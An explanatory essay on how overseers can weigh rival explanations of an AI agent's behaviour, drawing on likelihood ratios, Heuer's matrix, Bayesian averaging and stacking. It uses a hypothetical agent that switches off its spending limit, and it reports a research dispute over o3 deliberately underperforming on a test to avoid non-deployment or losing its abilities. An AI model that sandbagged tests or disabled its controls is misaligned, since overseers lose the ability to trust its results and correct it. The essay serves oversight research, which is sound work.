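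Readers must also be able to use the ratio. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 papers in which researchers gave people likelihood ratios, mostly in written accounts of criminal cases. Researchers can compare people's beliefs before and after to calculate the ratio those people effectively applied, and it was nearly always smaller than the one they were given. People often responded to a ratio of one million as if it were less than ten. A board member who starts at 1% and reads that the evidence is 1,000 times more probable under subversion should end at 91%, but she will end at 9% if she treats the 1,000 as 10.

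Some of this may be sensible distrust. In one of the studies, people gave less weight to a ratio for shoe prints than to the same ratio for DNA, and a reader who suspects that laboratories make mistakes has good reason to discount a figure of one million. But explaining likelihood ratios hardly helped. In another study, 7 of 232 people who had heard an explanation applied the ratio correctly, compared with 2 of 272 who had not, after excluding cases where the prosecutor's fallacy would have given the same answer. A reader commits this fallacy by taking "30 times more probable under subversion" to mean that the odds of subversion are 30 to 1.

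This evidence comes from forensics, and many of the participants were students or members of the public, so overseers of AI models may do better. The evidence also doesn't show that readers would understand posterior probabilities better, because Morrison and colleagues found no clear answer in earlier reviews about whether likelihood ratios are harder to understand than the alternatives.

Likelihood ratios can be guesses too. The review cites a study in which handwriting experts estimated how common various features were and were off by an average of 20 percentage points. In the deleted-script case, the ratio of 4 came from the investigator's guesses of 80% and 20%. If the true figures were 60% and 40%, the ratio would be 1.5. ENFSI advises experts to write down such probabilities before they examine the evidence, and to check how much the ratio changes under different assumptions.

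### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues on psychological grounds that software that advises people such as doctors should withhold recommendations. Such software usually recommends an answer and explains why the answer is right, and people tend either to ignore the recommendation or to follow it even when it is wrong. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which instead gives people evidence for and against whichever options they want to consider.

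In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses down to three. A doctor who selects one of them sees the features that support it, such as the lesion's location and scarring, and those that count against it, such as its asymmetric shape. Miller suggests that the tool might withhold the probabilities, because he suspects that people fixate on the most probable option as they do on a recommendation. He intends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore the options. Many decisions about a suspicious model would qualify, though an emergency shutdown would not.

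In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept every option open did not do much better. The best trainees quickly settled on an explanation and then looked for evidence against it. This seems to favour naming a leading explanation and trying hard to disprove it.

User studies of the approach have had mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw an AI tool's prediction and the evidence for it. Others saw the evidence for all three price ranges but no prediction. The second group made better decisions and relied on the tool less when it was wrong, but also slightly less when it was right.

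Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. In the study, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Kornowicz measured their accuracy by the Brier score, on which lower is better and always answering 50% earns 0.25. People who could call up evidence for and against averaged 0.230, those with no help averaged 0.200, and those who saw only the tool's probability averaged 0.173. The differences between the study's five groups were not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that evidence alone made people worse. But only 62.6% of those who could call up the evidence looked at both sides for all four strangers. An overseer with little time might well skip some of the evidence in a long report too.

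Miller later looked for a benefit that accuracy scores would miss. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some saw recommendations from an AI tool that was right 70% of the time, others could explore the evidence without a recommendation, and others had no help. Overall accuracy was about the same, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they accepted a theme. Those who only explored the evidence did not differ significantly in this respect from people with no help. Exploring the evidence took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

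A lower threshold could matter to an overseer who has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to call a model subversive. But the difference was modest. On a scale where zero means no leaning either way, people without help started at 1.16, meaning they were reluctant to accept themes. The estimated shift was 0.19 with a simple recommendation and 0.09 with evidence only. The recommendations therefore moved people closer to neutral, which isn't obviously a harm.

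### Heuer's matrix

Intelligence analysts have a more structured way to set out rival explanations, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The investigator first lists the hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the case differently, and then the evidence. Next she draws up a matrix and works across each row, asking whether the item is consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis. For the ordering agent, it might look like this:

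| Evidence | Misread instruction | Recklessness | Subversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spending limit was blocking an order | C | C | C |
| The agent had opened a page explaining what the limit was for | I | C | C |
| In a replay with a clearer instruction, it switched the limit off again | I | C | C |
| It mentioned the change in its daily summary | C | C | I |

The fourth step is to delete evidence that doesn't help separate the hypotheses, so the investigator removes the first row, which fits all three. The investigator then compares the columns and tries to reject hypotheses, since evidence that fits one explanation often fits others too. No evidence counts against recklessness, one item counts against subversion, and two count against a misread instruction.

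In the sixth step, she checks whether her conclusion depends on a few critical pieces of evidence. If software compiles the daily summary automatically, the agent didn't choose to disclose anything, and subversion explains the evidence as well as recklessness does. She then reports the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses. Finally, she names future observations that would change her view, such as the agent switching off a limit when no order is waiting.

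Heuer wanted analysts to discuss relative likelihood, so his method does not strictly support leaving it out. But his matrix produces no probabilities, and an investigator could give it to overseers unchanged.

The matrix doesn't show whether an "I" stands for strong or weak evidence, and it has no place for priors. Suppose the two items that count against a misread instruction are each only 1.5 times more probable under recklessness. If they are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 2.25. Starting from the earlier weights of 70 for a misread instruction and 22 for recklessness, a misread instruction would still lead by 70 to 49.5, even though the matrix ranks it last.

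### Trials of the matrix

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, tested the method on 50 intelligence analysts. One group had just been trained in it and had to use it, while the other worked without any set method. Both groups estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four invented tribes, using statistics from which the researchers could calculate the right answers. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate.

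The researchers achieved a much larger improvement after the analysts had finished, by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to sum to one and then combining the analysts' answers. This reduced the average error by 61%, but the method requires analysts to write down probabilities.

*The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how 50 analysts worked. Those trained in the method did not follow all its steps. There was mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, and it may have made judgements less consistent. The two papers share authors and a similar design, so they are not fully independent evidence.

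Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of Probability Judgments from Uncertain Evidence*, tested the method with sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real analysis. Among 227 participants, those who used the method gave no more coherent probabilities than those who didn't. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, had earlier found that the method reduced confirmation bias, but only among people without professional experience of analysis.

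Heuer thought the method would improve the odds of reaching the right answer, without guaranteeing it, and would leave a record of how the analyst had interpreted each piece of evidence. The trials count against the first claim but don't test the second. Defenders can also object that the researchers supplied the hypotheses and scored individuals on tidy problems, whereas real analysts have to think of the hypotheses themselves and often work in teams. That objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the method works better in teams.

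For an AI investigation, the record may be the more useful part. An outside auditor who knows that software writes the daily summaries can spot the mistake in the last row of the matrix and challenge it. The mistake would be harder to find in a report whose only finding was an 8% probability of subversion.

### Readers supply their own weights

The main objection to all these approaches is that overseers who have to choose a response will decide for themselves how much weight to give each explanation, and the layout of the list can then affect their choice.

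Suppose the supplier's managers read a list of three explanations for the ordering agent's behaviour and, without other guidance, treat them as equally likely. With the earlier costs, retraining would cost 26.7 on average and withdrawal 30, so they would retrain the agent. If the investigator then splits subversion into two entries, wanting to escape a control and wanting to hide spending, the managers would treat four entries as equally likely and give subversion a combined probability of 50%. Retraining would now cost 35 on average, so they would withdraw the agent instead, even though the investigator has found no new evidence and never stated a probability.

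Real readers may not weight a list so mechanically. In one of the studies that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, a substantial share of people did start from even odds, but the way the researchers asked the question may have encouraged this. Other readers will probably start with a stronger opinion. A manager who likes the agent can pick the misread instruction from the list, a manager who is nervous about it can pick subversion, and both can cite the report as support.

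An investigator can limit this without stating a prior by working backwards from the decision. With a likelihood ratio of 30, the probability of subversion passes the 40% needed to justify withdrawal only if the prior was above about 2.2%. She can tell the supplier's managers that withdrawal makes sense if they thought, before this evidence, that the agent had more than about a 2% chance of being subversive. That leaves them one specific question, but they may still have to ask her whether a prior above or below 2% is more plausible.

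## How statisticians weight and average rival models

An investigator who decides to assign probabilities to the explanations on her list needs a way to calculate them. Statisticians have developed several methods for comparing statistical models, which are formulas that assign a probability to every possible result of an experiment. These methods can give very different weights for the same data, and the weights don't all mean the same thing.

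Suppose the hospital supplier replays the ordering agent's task 200 times. Tests of similar agents suggest an agent that misread its instruction would switch off its spending limit in 10% of runs, and a reckless one would do so in 40%. The investigator gives the two hypotheses equal priors. The agent switches off the limit in 50 of the 200 runs, or 25%.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging starts with the same calculation as in the case of the deleted script. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, write the posterior weight of a hypothesis as

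$$P(H_k \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid H_k)\,P(H_k)}{\sum_{j} P(y \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

where $y$ is the data, $H_k$ is the hypothesis in question, $P(H_k)$ is its prior and the sum runs over every hypothesis $H_j$ on the list. The remaining term, $P(y \mid H_k)$, is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data. To forecast a future result $\tilde{y}$, the investigator averages the hypotheses' forecasts using these weights:

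$$P(\tilde{y} \mid y) = \sum_{k} P(\tilde{y} \mid H_k, y)\,P(H_k \mid y)$$

Each run in which the agent switches off the limit is four times as probable under recklessness (40% against 10%). Each run in which it leaves the limit alone is only two-thirds as probable (60% against 90%). With equal priors, the odds of recklessness are

$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.1}\right)^{50} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.9}\right)^{150} \approx 4{,}900$$

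or about 4,900 to 1. Recklessness gets a posterior weight of 99.98%, and the averaged forecast is that the agent will switch off the limit in 40% of future runs.

But the observed rate is 15 points away from both predictions. If the true rate were 40%, a batch of 200 runs would contain 50 or fewer cases about six times in a million. If it were 10%, a batch would contain 50 or more about once in a billion. The data are strong evidence against both hypotheses, but Bayes' rule only compares them with each other, so it favors recklessness, which fits the data less badly.

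### The penalty for flexible hypotheses

Both of these hypotheses name an exact rate. Many hypotheses leave something open, and the marginal likelihood then averages over the possibilities:

$$P(y \mid H_k) = \int P(y \mid \theta, H_k)\,p(\theta \mid H_k)\,d\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameter, the quantity left open, and $p(\theta \mid H_k)$ measures how plausible each value was before the data came in.

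Suppose the investigator adds a catch-all hypothesis, under which the agent has some other reason and every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. Under this hypothesis, every possible count from 0 to 200 has the same probability, 1 in 201. If the agent had switched off the limit in 80 runs, the catch-all with its rate set to 40% would have fitted the result as well as recklessness did. The result would still have favored recklessness by about 12 to 1, because recklessness fixed the rate at 40% in advance, while the catch-all divided its probability evenly among all the counts. *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2023) describes this as an automatic form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

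With 50 cases in 200 runs, the catch-all beats recklessness by about 1,600 to 1 despite the penalty, so adding it corrects the calculation. This catch-all is easier to calculate with than most because the result is a count with 201 possible values.

The size of the penalty depends on how she spreads the catch-all's prior probability over the possible rates. If she had allowed only rates between 15% and 35%, the catch-all would have beaten recklessness by about 8,200 to 1, five times the original ratio, with the same data and best-fitting rate. Yao and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a parameter almost certainly lies between −1 and 1 and its prior is already wide enough to be nearly flat over that range. Making the prior 10 or 100 times wider barely changes the estimate, but divides the statistical model's posterior weight by roughly 10 or 100.

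The priors on the parameters can distort the weights even when the list includes the true model. In one simulation, Yao and colleagues compared 15 nested regressions, each adding one variable to the last, where the largest was correct. Given enough data, most methods put all the weight on the correct model, but the priors kept Bayesian model averaging from doing so.

Subversion is a flexible hypothesis too. A subversive agent might switch off its limit often, only when it thinks nobody is checking, or never during a test. If the investigator lets subversion fit any result, she should give it little credit for fitting the one she got. The amount of credit depends on how likely she thinks each of these behaviors would be if the agent were subversive, and she has much less information to guide that choice than a statistician choosing the width of a prior.

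### Akaike weights and pseudo-BMA

Akaike weights avoid these priors by charging a fixed price for each parameter. Wagenmakers and Farrell (2004), in *AIC model selection using Akaike weights*, explain how to calculate them from the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

$$\text{AIC}_k = -2\ln L_k + 2V_k \qquad\qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-\Delta_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/2}}$$

$L_k$ is the probability of the data when statistical model $k$'s parameters take their best-fitting values, $V_k$ is the number of parameters, and $\Delta_k$ is the model's AIC minus the lowest AIC on the list.

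The catch-all has one parameter, its rate. With the rate at its best-fitting value of 25%, the catch-all makes the data about 21,000 times as probable as recklessness does. AIC divides this advantage by about 2.7, which leaves odds of 7,900 to 1 in favor of the catch-all. The marginal likelihood with the flat prior effectively divided the same advantage by 13.

A different penalty can also change which model ranks first. Wagenmakers and Farrell compare five hypothetical statistical models fitted to the same experiment. The Akaike weights are 61% for a model with three parameters and 22% for a simpler version with two. Under the Bayesian information criterion, which approximates the full Bayesian calculation and has a heavier penalty, the weights are 31% and 64%, respectively. Wagenmakers and Farrell interpret an Akaike weight as the probability that a model is the best approximation on the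 list, which doesn't require any of the models to be true. They add that another sample would most likely produce different weights.

Pseudo-BMA, short for pseudo-Bayesian model averaging, replaces the fixed penalty with a test of prediction. The investigator leaves out one result at a time, fits each statistical model to the rest and records the probability it gives to the result she left out:

$$w_k \propto \exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(y_i \mid y_{-i}, H_k)\right)$$

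Here $y_i$ is the result of run $i$, $y_{-i}$ are the results of all the other runs, and $n$ is the number of runs. A flexible statistical model that merely fits the data it was given will do badly at predicting results left out of the fitting.

Neither method helps when comparing a misread instruction with recklessness. The rates are fixed at 10% and 40%, so there are no parameters to penalise and nothing to refit, and both methods return the same odds of 4,900 to 1. Yao and colleagues also propose a variant, pseudo-BMA+, that allows for luck in the sample by repeating the calculation many times with random weights on the runs, then averaging the results. It gives recklessness a weight of about 78% and forecasts a rate of about 33%. These figures are less extreme, but the forecast is still well above the 25% observed.

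Vassend (2026) points out in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* that Bayesian model averaging and Akaike weights both exponentiate each candidate's score. A small advantage per observation therefore grows into a very large one as data accumulate, and the weight tends to concentrate on a single candidate even when a mixture would predict better.

### Occam's window

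Investigators with many hypotheses may want to drop the least likely. Occam's window is a rule for doing this in two steps. As *Bayesian Model Averaging of Chain Event Graphs for Robust Explanatory Modelling* (2022) sets it out, a hypothesis survives the first step if

$$\frac{\max_j P(H_j \mid y)}{P(H_k \mid y)} < \beta$$

where $\beta$ is a cut-off that the user chooses. The second step removes any hypothesis that contains a simpler and more probable one as a special case. For example, "the agent misread its instruction and was also short of time" would go if "the agent misread its instruction" had the higher posterior weight.

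The paper argues that, when people want to interpret the result, the window does more than save computing time. A long list may contain many poor explanations whose small weights add up to a large total, and these can obscure the good ones until there is a lot of data.

But the window can drop an unlikely explanation that overseers need to see. On the supplier's earlier list, a misread instruction is 8.75 times as probable as subversion, so a cut-off of 20 keeps subversion and a cut-off of 5 removes it. Investigators should therefore consider the possible damage when setting the cut-off, or exempt explanations that would mean serious harm if true.

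### Whether the truth is on the list

Statisticians call a problem M-closed if one of the candidate models is the process that generated the data, even though nobody knows which one. In an M-open problem, none of the candidates is that process, and nobody can write it down. In the intermediate case, M-complete, the analyst has a fuller account of the process in mind but uses simpler candidates because they are easier to compute or explain.

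When the true model is among the candidates (an M-closed problem) and the priors are sound, Bayesian model averaging is the best available method, and a hypothesis's posterior weight is the probability that it is true. If the true model isn't among the candidates, the weight normally moves towards the candidate closest to it. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a candidate predicts, on average, than the truth would. If the true rate is 25%, for example, a candidate that predicts 40% is closer than one that predicts 10%, although both are 15 points away.

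The supplier's calculation is M-open even if the agent really is reckless, because it treats recklessness as a rate of exactly 40%, and that rate is wrong. The figure of 99.98% is therefore almost no evidence about whether the agent is reckless. Investigators will often have this problem, since they have to turn a vague account of a motive into a numerical prediction before they can calculate with it.

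More data makes the averaged forecast worse. With 5 cases in 20 runs, the odds of recklessness are only 2.3 to 1 and the forecast is 31%. With 50 in 200, the forecast rises to 40%, further from the observed 25%. With 500 in 2,000, the odds are about $10^{37}$ to 1. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally doesn't correct a false statistical model.

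A common defence is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, so that the data count for less. A power of one half would reduce the supplier's odds from 4,900 to 1 to about 70 to 1, and a power of one tenth would reduce them to 2.3 to 1. This makes the odds less extreme, but it can't add the missing hypothesis to the comparison. Jewson reviews several ways to choose the power.

The favoured candidate can also change from one sample to the next, as *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) warns. If the agent had switched off its limit in 42 runs instead of 50, the odds would have been about 340 to 1 in favour of a misread instruction. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of eight runs. If the true rate is 25%, recklessness will get a weight above 99% in about 65% of batches of 200 runs, and a misread instruction will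 in about 11%.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, toss a fair coin and compare the hypotheses that it lands heads 40% and 60% of the time, which are equally wrong. Ideally, each hypothesis would keep a weight near one half. But after 1,000 tosses, each hypothesis's posterior weight is between 1% and 99% in only 27% of data sets, and after a million tosses in less than 1%. If the hypotheses are 42% and 60%, the first is less wrong and eventually gets nearly all the weight, but Yang and Zhu warn that the method may become "overconfident before it becomes reliable". After 1,000 tosses, the 60% hypothesis has more than 99% of the weight in nearly 15% of data sets.

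They think this may help explain a puzzle in biology. Researchers who reconstruct evolutionary trees from DNA get posterior probabilities of 100% so often that they commonly report only those below 100%, yet some of these near-certain trees contradict each other.

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found overconfident probabilities in an influential economics study that had compared nine versions of a statistical model of the economy. One version had a posterior probability of 0.99. When they resampled the data 1,000 times, one version scored above 0.99 in 35% of the samples, but which version it was varied among five of the nine. The economists had kept using the basic version, which had a probability of 0.01.

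The mathematical analysis covers only linear regression, but the conditions it identifies also occur in investigations of AI models. Overconfidence is likely when the candidates are few and very different from one another, when each is flexible in its own way, and when they underestimate how much the data vary. A short list of sharply different motives meets the first condition. The third will often hold too, because replays from one transcript share its quirks and so vary less than the agent's behaviour in general.

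Some statisticians defend Bayesian weights even when every candidate model is false. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites the argument that a weighted mixture can approximate processes that no single candidate describes. It also records the main objection, that it seems illogical to assign a prior probability to a model you know is false. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) avoids this objection by interpreting the posterior weight as the probability that a candidate is the most useful one in the family at hand. A board that reads "99.98% reckless" is unlikely to understand the figure in this sense.

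### Stacking

Stacking drops the question of which candidate is true and looks for the mixture that predicts best. It chooses the weights $w_k$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \left(\sum_{k} w_k\,P(y_i \mid y_{-i}, H_k)\right) \qquad \text{with } w_k \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Stacking, like pseudo-BMA, uses each candidate's predictions of results that weren't used to fit it, but it scores the mixture of candidates as a whole instead of scoring each one separately. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that stacking also has a Bayesian justification in large samples when the true statistical model isn't available.

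If the supplier gives recklessness a weight of $w$, the mixture predicts that the agent will switch off its limit at a rate of $0.1 + 0.3w$. The total score for the 200 runs is

$$50 \ln(0.1 + 0.3w) + 150 \ln(0.9 - 0.3w)$$

This is highest when the predicted rate equals the observed 25%, which requires $w$ to be one half. Stacking therefore weights the two hypotheses equally and forecasts the rate correctly, whereas Bayesian averaging forecast 40% from the same data and hypotheses.

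Vassend suggests treating predictive weights like these as degrees of trust in each candidate's accuracy. The weights of one half don't mean that the agent is as likely to have misread its instruction as to be reckless. With 500 cases in 2,000 runs, the evidence against both numerical hypotheses would be far stronger, but the weights would still be one half.

In *Bayesian Aggregation*, Yao (2019) offers another interpretation of a stacking weight, as roughly the share of cases in which that candidate predicts best, if the candidates' predictions are far enough apart. The predictions in the supplier's example are too close together for this to hold. Recklessness predicts better in the 25% of runs where the agent switches off the limit, but its weight is 50%.

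A correct overall forecast can hide an important difference between runs. Suppose a person reviewed the orders in 100 of the 200 runs, and the agent switched off the limit in 10 of those runs and in 40 of the 100 without a reviewer. The total is still 50 and the stacked forecast is still 25%, but if the supplier then removes the reviewers, the rate will be 40%. Yao describes an extension, hierarchical stacking, that lets the weights vary with the circumstances. It could give most of the weight to the 10% prediction when there is a reviewer and to the 40% prediction when there isn't. With so few conditions, the investigator could also report the two rates separately.

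Stacking handles duplicate hypotheses better than the other methods do. Suppose the agent had switched off its limit in 5 of 20 runs, which favours recklessness by 2.3 to 1. If the investigator lists three reworded versions of the misread instruction, all predicting 10%, and gives every entry an equal prior, the three versions get a combined posterior weight of 56%. Stacking still forecasts 25%, however many copies she adds. Bayesian analysts can correct for this by giving smaller priors to hypotheses that resemble each other, but only if they notice the resemblance.

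Stacking can't forecast a rate outside the range of its candidates' forecasts. If the agent had switched off its limit in 100 of the 200 runs, the method would put all the weight on recklessness and forecast 40%. Stacking can also be unstable with little data. Vassend's alternative penalises candidates that fit past data much better than they predict new data. In his tests, it did as well as stacking or better, especially with small samples.

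Dividing weight among several models doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, had a language model write 250 candidate statistical models for each of three tasks, predicting losses from hurricanes, floods and wildfires in US counties. They discarded the models that didn't run, fitted the rest to 20 counties and tested them on 10 others. Bayesian averaging gave a weight of at least 0.998 to a single candidate in every task, while stacking divided the weight between two or three. For hurricanes, stacking gave essentially no weight to the candidate that received nearly all of it under Bayesian averaging. The two methods predicted the held-out losses about equally well.

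Bhide and colleagues think the more even weights represent the uncertainty better, but acknowledge that they haven't shown that the weights match the true uncertainty. The mixture still depends on the quality and variety of the candidates. An AI agent that writes 250 explanations for another model's behaviour could leave out the right one, as a human investigator could.

### Forecasts and motives

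Averaging is most useful to people who care more about an outcome than its explanation. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Conceptual Introduction to Bayesian Model Averaging* gives the example of a passenger who wants to know when a train will arrive and doesn't much mind which of several scenarios leads to its arrival. Averaging would similarly suit a supplier that wants to know how often its agent will switch off the limit next month under the same conditions.

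Averaging can also forecast the effect of a fix if each hypothesis predicts one. Suppose rewording the instruction would reduce the rate to 2% if the agent had misread it, 15% if the agent is reckless and 30% if it is subversive. With the earlier weights of 70%, 22% and 8%, the average is

$$0.70 \times 2\% + 0.22 \times 15\% + 0.08 \times 30\% = 7.1\%$$

The supplier should expect a rate near 2%, 15% or 30%, because none of the hypotheses predicts the average of 7.1%. A board that saw only the average might rule out a rate of 30%, so the investigator should report the separate forecasts as well. The supplier could then test the forecasts, because a few dozen replays with the new wording would probably show whether the rate was closer to 2% or 30%.

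Stacking weights are less suitable for this because stacking chooses them to predict runs with the old instruction, and two hypotheses can predict the same results for those runs but different results after the fix. If the misreading and subversion hypotheses both predicted a 25% rate with the old wording, any division of the weight between them would score equally well. The supplier would have to try the new wording before stacking could distinguish them.

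No method of averaging produces an averaged motive. A weight of 8% on subversion doesn't mean the agent is slightly subversive, and weights of 70% on a mistake and 22% on recklessness don't describe a blend of the two that a fix could target. The overseers can use the weights to compare the expected costs of their responses, as the supplier did, but any response must address an agent with particular reasons for what it does. Whether evidence about a model can support weights on its motives at all is a separate problem.

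### Choosing the single best candidate

The usual alternative to averaging is to select the statistical model with the best score and discard the others. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues argue in *Bayesian model averaging* that analysts who do this then proceed as if the selected model had generated the data. These analysts ignore the chance that they selected the wrong model, so their conclusions are overconfident and their decisions are riskier than they realise.

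With 5 cases in 20 runs, the recklessness explanation has a posterior weight of only 70%. An investigator who selected it would forecast a rate of 40%, whereas averaging would give 31%, closer to the observed 25%. With 50 cases in 200 runs, averaging by Bayesian weights no longer improves the forecast, because recklessness has nearly all the weight and both approaches give 40%. The investigator would then expect between 30 and 50 cases in the next 100 runs, when the likely number is about 25.

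According to Yao, the best mixture never predicts worse than the best single candidate in large samples. Chen, Klusowski and Tan (2024) prove a stronger result in *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*. For nested regressions that differ by at least three dimensions, a version of stacking has strictly lower expected error than the single regression chosen by a criterion such as AIC, and the advantage is greater when the data are noisy. Chen and colleagues accept that a mixture can be harder to interpret, which is one reason researchers in economics, biology and psychology still select a single model. Overseers have the same reason to want a single explanation.

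Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024) point out in *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* that an analyst may try dozens of statistical models, choose one that barely came out ahead and report it as if it had been the only candidate. An investigator who tests a dozen explanations of an AI model's behaviour and reports only the winner hides the search in the same way.

Nold and colleagues recommend simulating data from the fitted statistical model and comparing them with the real data. This check works with either approach. If the investigator simulated 200 runs at a rate of 40%, she would nearly always get between 60 and 100 cases. She would see that the 50 she observed didn't fit, even if recklessness was the only hypothesis she had left.

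Yao and colleagues would ideally go further and build one larger statistical model that includes the candidates as special cases. For the ordering agent, this only means treating the rate as unknown and estimating it from the runs, which gives 25%, with a 95% range of roughly 19% to 31%. The supplier could use that estimate to forecast the agent's behaviour under the same conditions without choosing between the two hypotheses. The investigator would still have to explain why the agent behaves this way. She could report that recklessness fits the count better than a misread instruction, but that neither hypothesis, as she stated it, fits the count.

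## Whether evidence about a model's motives can support weights

The hospital supplier could count how often its ordering agent switched off the spending limit, but an investigator has to infer the agent's motives from what it did, what it wrote and what its internals looked like. If that evidence can't distinguish a misread instruction from subversion, careful arithmetic can't justify giving 70% to the first and 8% to the second.

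### The dispute over o3

A finding should change the weights only if it is more likely under one motive than under another. Researchers who disagreed about OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, discovered that several of their findings failed this test.

The argument was about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. o3 had to take an arithmetic test and read in a file that if a model scored above 50%, its developers would not deploy it and would erase its knowledge of arithmetic. o3 then sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. It may have wanted to be deployed or to keep its abilities, or it may have taken the file as a hint that the user wanted a low score.

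Aditya and Gerson favoured confusion as the explanation. In a similar test they had run on DeepSeek R1, the model's chain of thought often showed uncertainty about what the user wanted. They made two sets of edits to clear this up without ordering the model to do its best. In one, they deleted a sentence about wanting to see if the model could be deployed, lengthened the file and marked the passage on consequences as meant for developers only. In the other, they moved that passage into a log of changes, with a note that the rules still applied but the model wasn't supposed to see them. R1 almost stopped sandbagging. o3 stopped too, although the researchers could not read its full chain of thought. They concluded that confusion explained nearly all the sandbagging in both models.

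A researcher who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* objected. That paper, which contains a larger set of experiments on o3, had concluded that confusion was not a sufficient explanation and that o3 was at least partly trying to avoid the consequences.

Much of the evidence for this fitted both readings. o3 stopped sandbagging only after many explicit instructions to perform well. A model that wanted to be deployed might behave this way, but so might a confused one weighing clear instructions against a suggestive file. o3 also sandbagged only when the stated consequence concerned deployment or the loss of its abilities. Aditya and Gerson replied that the prompt had opened with the sentence about deployment, so only a consequence about deployment would conflict with it and cause confusion. When o3 graded its own transcripts, it remarked that nobody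 would believe it had been confused. But a model reading a transcript afterwards may not know why the model in it acted as it did, and the objector had never relied on this finding.

Aditya and Gerson then said that strong evidence against them would come from removing the sentence about deployment and varying the consequences again, and the objector already had the data. Across seven versions of the prompt, o3 showed no statistically significant sandbagging when the consequence was a spreadsheet update, a loss of points or a change in European regulation. With a minimal prompt that left out the deployment sentence, the original consequences still produced an accuracy gap of 10.6 percentage points. When the prompt asked for the model's maximum performance, the threat to erase its knowledge produced a gap of 14.4 points.

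Aditya and Gerson accepted that these results answered their objection, and regretted how strongly they had worded their conclusion about o3. The objector agreed that o3's behaviour in their version of the test was consistent with confusion, and said the earlier paper claimed only that at least some of the sandbagging came from a wish to avoid the consequences. The two sides still disagree about the edits that stopped o3 from sandbagging. The objector thinks the edits prove nothing, because some combination of edits will almost always remove a misbehaviour. Aditya and Gerson reply that they developed the edits on R1 and applied them to o3 without searching for ones that worked.

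An investigator can avoid some of this by writing down, before each experiment, how probable each result would be under each motive. If a gradual decline in sandbagging is 80% probable under both motives, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the experiment isn't worth running. She also has to state exactly which claim she is weighing. A wish to be deployed could be 95% likely to play some part in o3's sandbagging and still be unlikely to play a large one.

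### Many explanations of one small network

Different motives should leave different traces in a network, so looking inside a model might show which motive produced its behavior. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual standards of interpretability research single out one explanation of what a network computes, which is a simpler question.

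They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two combinations that give 1.

The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give every right answer when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found 535.8 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 explanations in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

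As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but didn't eliminate the ambiguity. Preferring the simplest interpretation didn't single one out either.

These are toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but they think somebody would have to show why. Many of the explanations also differ only in which neurons perform the computation, a difference that wouldn't matter to an overseer.

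One response is to stop asking for a unique explanation and require only that an explanation predicts behaviour or helps people control it. An investigator can then group explanations that predict the same behaviour in every situation the overseers care about, and give each group one weight. If two explanations predict different behaviour, she can usually design an experiment to distinguish between them.

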